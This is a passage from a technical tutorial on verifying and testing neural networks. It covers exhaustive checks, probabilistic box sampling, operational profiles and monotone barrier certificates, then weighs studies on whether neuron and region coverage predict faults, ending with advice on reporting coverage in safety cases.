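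A network with five inputs that each take 40 values has 40^5, or about 102 million, possible combinations of input values. At a million runs per second, testing them all takes under two minutes. With 400 values for each input, it would take about four months. Coarser rounding saves time but changes the output more. In the example network, rounding both inputs to steps of 0.1 can change f by up to 0.1.

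Image classifiers already have quantised inputs, but 784 pixels with 256 values each allow about 10^1888 images, so exhaustive testing is feasible only for very limited changes to an image. Setting any two pixels of one image to any values gives about 20 billion combinations, which take under six hours to test at a million runs per second. Testing all combinations for three pixels would take over 40 years at the same rate.

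An exhaustive check gives an exact answer for every input on the list. If the check runs the real program on the real hardware, the answer also accounts for rounding errors inside the network. The check assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input and that no other input can reach the network, so the step that rounds inputs must be part of the deployed system.

### Sampling each box

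Random tests can show that failures probably fill only a small part of a box, though they can't prove that it contains none. If more than a fraction 1 − R of the box fails, a random test passes with probability below R, and n independent tests all pass with probability below R^n. When all n tests pass, the tester can therefore claim with confidence 1 − R^n that at least a fraction R of the box is safe.

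One random test per box, the minimum for full safety coverage, is weak evidence by this standard. It gives 50% confidence that at least half of the box is safe, and only 0.5% confidence that at least 99.5% of it is. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of one box is safe, 1,379 random tests must all pass.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use this to map the safe part of an input space:

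1. Run n random tests in a box and record the lowest and highest output.
2. If the lowest is not negative, label the box safe. If the highest is negative, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise cut the box in half and repeat for each half, down to a minimum size.

With many boxes, the chance that at least one label is wrong increases. For m boxes and an overall confidence α, the number of tests per box must satisfy

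n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) ÷ log R

About 3,250 tests per box are enough for 99.9% overall confidence at R = 99.5% with up to 10,000 boxes. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500. Including the boxes that the method later splits in m is safest, because each check is another chance to accept a bad box.

On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, the method found 335 safe boxes in 0.4 seconds, filling 78.5% of the domain. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave a safe share of 79.1%. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, the method found 545 safe boxes in about a minute, filling 64.7% of the domain. A separate estimate from a million random inputs put the safe share at 67.6%, but such an estimate doesn't show where the safe inputs are.

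The number of tests per box does not depend on the number of inputs, which is a great advantage over a grid. But the guarantee only limits the volume of failures, and a dangerous failure can occupy almost no volume. In the earlier variant of the example network with the constant 0.999, the failing area is less than a millionth of the square. The chance that 3,500 random tests find this area is about 0.13%, so the method will almost certainly label the whole square safe. The claim that at least 99.5% of the square is safe is then true, but an attacker can still use the failing input (1, 0).

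Marzari and colleagues used a conventional verifier to confirm two results in which their method had labelled the whole domain safe, one for a navigation network and one for a collision-warning network. Without such a check, the guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each box labelled safe to fail, and it relies on independent tests spread evenly over the box.

### Weighting boxes by how often they occur

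Most systems receive some inputs far more often than others. A reliability estimate takes this into account by dividing the input space into cells and estimating how often an input in use falls into each. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. The chance that the next input fails is then

(chance of cell 1 × failure rate in cell 1) + (chance of cell 2 × failure rate in cell 2) + …

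with one term for each cell.

Suppose the original example network's four cells are the quarters of the unit square, and inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The table gives two possible operational profiles.

| Cell | Failure rate | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0% | 90% | 81% |
| Upper left | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Lower right | 65.5% | 1% | 10% |
| Upper right | 8% | 3% | 3% |

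In use, the same network fails on 0.9% of inputs under profile A and 6.8% under profile B, compared with 18.4% of inputs spread evenly over the whole square.

Testers rarely know a cell's true failure rate, so they estimate it from tests. If n random tests in a cell all pass, the failure rate may still be above zero, but it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 passing tests, a cell that receives 90% of inputs adds at most 0.09 percentage points to the estimate. A cell that receives 1% of inputs needs only 30 passing tests to keep its contribution to 0.1 percentage points. Safety coverage gives both cells equal weight.

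This kind of estimate bounds how often the system fails if the profile is right and the tests in each cell resemble the inputs that occur there. It doesn't show that any cell is free of failures, and it doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose an input from the rarest cell every time. The profile is hard to estimate for images because even a large data set leaves nearly all cells empty.

### When the direction of change is known

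A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. Within a box, its output is lowest at the corner where every input is lowest. One test at that corner therefore shows whether the output stays above a safety threshold throughout the box, however large the box or steep the function.

The same idea works if raising an input always lowers the output, as long as the tester knows the direction for each input. In the left half of the repaired example network, raising either input never lowers f, so its lowest value there is 1.1, at (0, 0). In the right half, raising x1 always lowers f and raising x2 never does, so the lowest value is 0.1, at (1, 0). These two tests prove the requirement for the whole square.

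In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) apply the principle to systems that change over time, such as motorway traffic, and must never enter a set of unsafe states. They train a neural network as a barrier certificate, a function B that is below some threshold on all starting states and above it on all unsafe ones. If no step of the system can take B from below the threshold to above it, the system stays safe forever.

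A water tank shows how a few tests can establish this. Suppose the level x lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.2 or lower, and becomes 0.5·x + 0.2 after each hour. The tank is unsafe at 0.8 or higher. Let B be the level and 0.45 the threshold, and divide the range into four intervals of width 0.25. Only the first two contain levels at or below the threshold. Their upper ends, 0.25 and 0.5, lead to 0.325 and 0.45. A higher level now means a higher level next hour, so no other starting point in these two intervals can lead to a level above 0.45. Two simulator runs therefore prove that the tank never reaches the unsafe level.

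Alavi and colleagues cover the state space with boxes and check corners in the same way. If the checks fail, the algorithm refines the cover and retrains the certificate. For a population model with two variables, they needed nine samples, compared with a million for a method based on Lipschitz constants. With 100 variables, they needed 107 samples and 10 seconds, while the Lipschitz method ran out of memory. They also certified a traffic model with 1,000 variables, using 151,001 samples and about nine minutes.

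The algorithm may fail to find a certificate, but if it returns one, the proof covers every state. The guarantee requires that the system be monotone and that raising any variable of an unsafe state give another unsafe state, as when a road is too crowded. The user has to know from the physics that the system is monotone, because the samples don't establish it. Alavi and colleagues also prove that the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but this assumes that the number of boxes in the initial cover doesn't grow with the number of variables, as it would with a regular grid.

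Ordinary image classifiers are not monotone, since brightening a pixel can make a digit look more like a 3 in one image and less like one in another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the effects that raise a variable from those that lower it. For a ReLU layer, separating positive from negative weights gives the interval arithmetic described earlier, whose ranges can be too wide to determine whether a box is safe.

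## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Full region coverage is out of reach for most networks, so a tester usually has to decide whether to raise a partial score. Raising it is worthwhile if suites with higher coverage find more faults, but nobody appears to have checked this for safety coverage. Sun and colleagues define the criterion but don't measure it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues compare six other criteria on trained networks and mention safety coverage only as a proposal outside their study. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) lists neuron coverage and variants of MC/DC among the structural criteria in the DeepConcolic tool.

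The evidence is therefore indirect, because it concerns criteria such as neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage, which full region coverage implies once unreachable objectives are removed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that no theory guarantees that a more demanding criterion finds more faults, and that experiments have not settled the question.

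### Adversarial examples in ten small networks

In 2018, Sun and colleagues tested ten digit-recognition networks, each at least 97% accurate, and reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, which they took as support for their criteria.

The search might have found these adversarial examples without any coverage goal. Every linear program minimised the largest change to any pixel, an objective that Sun and colleagues chose in order to find good adversarial examples. Anyone who makes thousands of slightly altered images will probably find some that the network mislabels. The experiment had no comparison set with the same starting images, the same number of tests and similar distances but no coverage goal, so we can't tell whether coverage helped find these examples.

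Sun and colleagues also mention, however, that they could easily reach high neuron coverage by selecting a few of their generated tests that were not adversarial, so a suite can have high coverage and find no faults.

Comparing the ten networks with each other gives only weak evidence that higher coverage finds more faults. In 29 of the 45 possible pairs of networks, the network with higher sign-sign coverage also had the larger share of adversarial pairs. In 14 it had the smaller share, and the other two were tied on one of the measures. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, is therefore (29 − 14)/45 = 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of ten networks would give a value at least that far from zero about one time in five.

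The share of tests that are adversarial also depends on how far the search moves from the original image. On VGG16, the photograph classifier, 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests generated for sign-sign coverage were adversarial, depending on the size of the neuron groups. With a different objective, which pushed neurons beyond their highest values on the training data, the share was 22.7%. But those adversarial examples were much further from the original images, so the larger share doesn't mean that objective is better.

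### Larger suites raise both figures

Adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults found, even if coverage plays no part in finding them. In the example network, where f must be positive, one random test reaches 25% of the regions and has an 18% chance of failing. Ten random tests reach 86% of the regions on average and have an 87% chance of including a failure. Coverage and the chance of a failure are strongly correlated here because both rise with the number of tests.

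A fair comparison keeps the number of tests the same. The table does this for suites of four tests.

| How the tester chooses four tests | Region coverage | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random in the whole square | Varies | 56% |
| One at random in each region | 100% | 66% |
| All at random in the "only u2 on" region | 25% | 93% |
| All at random in the "both off" region | 25% | 0% |

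Concentrating the tests in the right region helps far more here than spreading them over all the regions, which helps only a little, even though concentrating them leaves three regions untested. But a tester who doesn't know where the failures are can't deliberately choose that region, so spreading the tests is still a sensible default.

### Suites of equal size

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the size fixed at 100 images per suite. They used eight networks: four that recognise digits, two that classify small photographs and two that choose a steering angle for a car. For each suite, they proceeded as follows:

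1. Choose 100 images at random, with every class equally represented.
2. Alter the images with one of two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner or projected gradient descent.
3. Add a term to the attack's objective that rewards evenly spread neuron outputs within a layer. This switches on neurons that would otherwise stay off. The term's weight ranged from 0 to 100,000.
4. Record neuron coverage and the share of images on which the attack succeeded, which served as the fault count.

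They repeated this for 2,095 suites, with over 200,000 images in total. Some versions of neuron coverage count a neuron as covered only if its output exceeds a threshold, so they measured coverage at four thresholds. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 combinations.

Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in only two of the 64 combinations. Both came from the same network under the same attack, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.76. In a similar but shallower network, the coefficients for the same attack and thresholds were −0.18 and −0.23. The correlation was negative in 33 of the 64 combinations, and eight gave no result.

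Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured realism with two scores for judging computer-generated images. Of 64 results, one showed a strong positive link between coverage and realism, and 44 showed a negative link. They also checked whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes. Three results showed a strong positive link between coverage and evenness, and 21 showed a negative link, so raising coverage often skewed the answers toward some classes.

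This study is the most useful one for a tester because Harel-Canada and colleagues kept the suite size fixed, but the way they raised coverage may account for part of the result. The extra term competes with the attack, and an attack with two goals will usually do worse at each. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. The experiment therefore shows that forcing neuron coverage up can reduce the number of faults found, but it doesn't show whether a suite that already has higher coverage finds fewer. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

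They note a parallel in ordinary software, where Inozemtseva and colleagues found that code coverage may not correlate with the detection of defects either.

### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. The researchers trained 25 networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and attacked each in three ways. They retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave 100 networks including the originals. For every network they computed 25 metrics, including eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness, and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient. They found limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage doesn't help improve robustness.

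Robustness depends only on the network, but coverage also depends on the tests, so a tester can raise coverage with better tests without making the network more robust. Higher coverage could therefore expose more faults within one network even if coverage and robustness are only weakly correlated across networks. A weak correlation does undermine the use of a high coverage score as a sign that a network is robust.

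The two measures of robustness are also approximate. One is a Lipschitz bound calculated by multiplying the bounds for separate layers, the method that gave 6 instead of 2 for the example network. The other, the CLEVER score, is a statistical estimate of the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Errors in either measure would make a real relationship harder to detect, but they are unlikely to hide a very strong one.

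### One test set, many scores

The choice of coverage criterion and threshold can affect a score more than the choice of tests. Usman and colleagues used their tool, DNNCov, to measure the coverage of standard test sets on LeNet-1, which recognises digits, ResNet20, which classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aeroplane's position on a runway from a camera image.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
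|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| Sign-sign coverage, for groups of neurons | 5.8% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

At threshold 0, the first two test sets already have full neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding unusual behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%, so a tester who stopped there would have missed it. TinyTaxiNet's score of 67.7% doesn't necessarily mean the tests are poor, because some of the uncovered neurons may be off for every possible runway image.

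Coverage also depends on the network's architecture. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured neuron coverage in ten image classifiers with 5 to 54 layers. They conclude that coverage falls as networks get deeper, but their figures don't show this consistently. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage rose from 24% to 64% when a small digit network grew from five layers to seven. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the deepest network's coverage from 99.95% to 20.4% on the same images. They didn't measure faults, so the study can't show which of these settings is most useful.

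Region coverage needs no threshold, which is an advantage, though it has its own choices about boxes and sums of zero.

### A reply: measuring how outputs spread

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that existing coverage criteria have little connection with the quality of a test suite. They blame the practice of recording each neuron separately as on or off. This loses information because a neuron's output is a continuous number and neurons in the same layer tend to vary together.

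Their alternative, NLC (short for "neural coverage"), measures how widely a layer's outputs are spread. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j) ÷ m²

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, or the variance of one neuron's output if i = j. The score for a whole network is the sum over its layers.

In the example network, the hidden neurons output (0, 0), (0, 0.05), (0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0.1) on the four passing tests from the earlier section on full coverage. NLC for these tests is 0.0139. Adding the worst failing input, (1, 0), raises it to 0.0226, because u2 outputs 0.5 on that input and its previous maximum was 0.1. Region coverage was already 100%, so this test can't raise it.

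Adding the harmless input (0.2, 0.3) instead lowers NLC to 0.0129. Both neurons are off at that input, so it adds another pair of zeros, which reduces the average spread. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can fall this way, and they update the score only when it rises.

Yuan and colleagues tested their criterion, NLC, by checking whether it ranked test suites in the order of diversity they expected. For a network that judges whether a film review is positive, they compared the real test reviews with two sets of copies made by shuffling the words in 100 reviews. One set was as large as the test set and the other was ten times larger. NLC was 1,280 for the real reviews, 133 for the larger shuffled set and 11 for the smaller one, which matched the expected order.

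A criterion that counts patterns of the most active neurons did not give this order. In one setting, it counted 20,252 patterns for the real reviews and 101,789 for the larger set of shuffled copies. Region coverage also counts patterns, so a tester might likewise be able to raise its score with text that no one would write.

The film review network is an LSTM, an older design for processing text. Most current large language models use smooth activation functions, so they don't have the exact activation regions that safety coverage requires.

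### What a coverage criterion must do

Kim and colleagues object that NLC isn't a coverage criterion at all. In their view, a criterion has to meet three demands:

- adding a test must never lower the score
- the order of the tests must not matter
- the score must have a known maximum, so that the tester can tell when to stop

NLC fails the first demand as originally defined. If it is updated only when it rises, it fails the second. Kim and colleagues give an example with a single neuron, where two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 and two others produce +5 and −5. If the larger outputs come first, the variance is 100, and the smaller ones are discarded because they would lower it. If the smaller outputs come first, all four are kept and the variance is 62.5.

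They also shuffled each real test set 20 times. For VGG16 on the ImageNet photographs, the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest, even though the images were the same. NLC also has no upper limit, so no score shows that testing is complete. For another photograph classifier, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on it.

Kim and colleagues are equally critical of the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used as a test. Copies that look like duplicates to a person may still produce very different neuron outputs. And a suite that finds many faults can have low coverage if it contains only unusual inputs.

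They planted mistakes in copies of a network, a technique called mutation testing. They then compared an ordinary test set with an altered version in which every image kept its original predicted label. Yuan and colleagues had ranked this kind of altered set below the ordinary one. The altered set detected 46 of 101 faulty copies, and the ordinary set detected 44. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it shows that the assumed ranking can fail.

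Most studies count only adversarial examples as faults. Kim and colleagues recommend a wider range, including natural images that the network mislabels and developers' mistakes in code or training settings. To measure how a criterion responds, they suggest starting with a small test suite and adding tests to it in steps.

### Safety coverage against the same demands

Safety coverage meets the first two demands if the tester fixes the network, the domain and the boxes in advance. Once a test has reached a box, that box stays covered when more tests are added, and the order of the tests does not affect coverage.

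Safety coverage meets the third demand only in theory. The maximum is 100%, but a tester who doesn't know the number of regions can't work out how close the suite is to it. The tester can still count the regions reached so far. This count never falls as tests are added, but like NLC it has no obvious stopping point.

Dividing the number of regions the tests reach by the number discovered so far gives only an upper bound on coverage, and this bound can fall even if the test suite doesn't change. If the tests reach 1,000 regions, the bound drops from 83% to 50% when the enumeration grows from 1,200 regions to 2,000.

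An estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing can replace the unknown total number of regions for some purposes. The number of regions that exactly one test has reached, divided by the number of tests, estimates the chance that the next test from the same source will land in a new region. With 10,000 independent tests and 300 regions reached only once, the chance is about 3%, so more tests of the same kind will add little. The estimate doesn't cover inputs from other sources or give the number of regions not yet reached.

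For a large network, even the number of regions reached may be of little use. In the small diabetes network, records often shared an activation pattern, but the digit classifier, with 152 hidden neurons, may have so many regions that most images have a pattern of their own. If every image does, any suite of 1,000 different images reaches exactly 1,000 regions, and the count can't distinguish a good suite from a bad one of the same size.

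### Patterns over fewer neurons

Recording only some of the neurons can make the score informative again. With ten neurons there are at most 1,024 patterns, so many tests will share a pattern and missing patterns are easier to notice. However, some patterns may be unreachable, and the score ignores the other neurons. Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating on neurons or layers that earlier analysis has linked to faulty behaviour.

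Several existing criteria reduce the work in a similar way:

- **Top-k neuron patterns** record which k neurons in each layer have the largest outputs. In a layer of ten neurons with k = 2, there are 45 possible choices if their order is ignored, compared with 1,024 on/off patterns.
- **Neuron path coverage** uses a network's gradients to identify the most influential neurons in each layer. It then groups the resulting paths by their distance from one another.
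- **Sign-sign coverage with top weights** keeps only the pairs with the largest connecting weights. For the 152-neuron digit classifier, keeping ten per decision neuron reduces 2,860 objectives to 850. Sun and colleagues found similar coverage and similar shares of adversarial examples with and without this restriction.

A criterion that needs fewer tests can find as many faults as region coverage. In the example network with k = 1, the criterion records which hidden neuron has the larger output, which gives two patterns if we ignore inputs for which both neurons are off. The second neuron has the larger output throughout the lower right quarter of the square, where 65.5% of inputs fail. Two random tests, one for each pattern, have a 67% chance of finding a failure, compared with 66% for four tests that cover every region.

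This is luck, because most of the failures happen to be in that quarter. If f were negative only in the "both off" region, the two tests would miss the fault and full region coverage would catch it. So the best criterion depends on where the faults are, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

Reducing the number of test objectives doesn't always make a criterion practical. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because it was infeasible to compute for modern networks. The smallest network in their experiments had over 6,000 neurons.

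### Measuring the inputs instead

A black-box measure is based on how varied the inputs are and doesn't use the neurons. One such measure, the test set diameter, compares files by how much smaller they become when compressed together. Two nearly identical images share most of their information, so they add little to the score.

Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closer to a coverage criterion. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that summarises each input as a short list of features, and counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Suppose there are ten features, each divided into five ranges. Each pair of features has 25 combinations, and there are 45 pairs, so the maximum is 1,125. A tester can count these combinations without knowing the classifier's activation regions.

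Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on neurons. It seems more promising than raising neuron coverage for its own sake, but it depends on how well the autoencoder describes the inputs. It can also miss faults that are specific to one classifier, because the same test images keep the same score even if a developer retrains the classifier and introduces a new fault.

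### What a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sun and colleagues expect coverage to contribute evidence of robustness to a safety case. The studies above give little reason to treat higher coverage as evidence of fewer faults, but the uncovered parts can still be informative.

Aviation software guidance already uses coverage this way. Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests missed. Missed code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. For learned components, Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 set of safety objectives for autonomous systems that calls for "an appropriate level of coverage", a phrase that specifies neither the criterion nor the percentage.

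A developer can similarly ask whether an untested activation region represents a real situation missing from the test data, such as driving in fog, or whether no input will ever fall there in use. A neuron that never switches on may be unnecessary, and Usman and colleagues suggest using coverage results to find neurons to remove.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains fog, the tests may exercise every neuron and still not show how the network behaves in fog. Usman and colleagues measured low boundary scores on the standard test sets, which fits this concern. Very few neurons went outside their training range, so these test sets are close to the training data. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the tests represent the conditions of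 use.

Anyone who reports a safety coverage score should give enough detail for another tester to reproduce it. The table shows what this could look like for the original example network and the 152-neuron digit classifier.

| What to report | Example network | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The unit square | All images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1 |
| Units counted | Activation regions with an interior; a sum of zero counts as on | The same |
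| Total and how it was found | 4, by exact enumeration | Unknown; the upper bound is above 10^43 |
| Tests | The four passing tests from the earlier section | 10,000 labelled images |
| Units reached | 4, or 100% | At most 10,000; no percentage available |
| Oracle | f must be positive | The label a person gave the image |
| Results | No failures found; failures exist near (1, 0) | Up to 3% wrong labels |

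If the units are boxes, the report must also give the rule for drawing them, confirm that the tester set them before choosing the tests, and state how much of the domain they leave out. When a network has too many regions to enumerate, it is more honest to report the number reached than a percentage of a guessed total.

It also helps to list how many tests reached each region. Two suites can have the same coverage even if one has a single test in most regions and the other has dozens. DNNCov reports this kind of distribution for the criteria it measures, which shows the developer where there are few tests.
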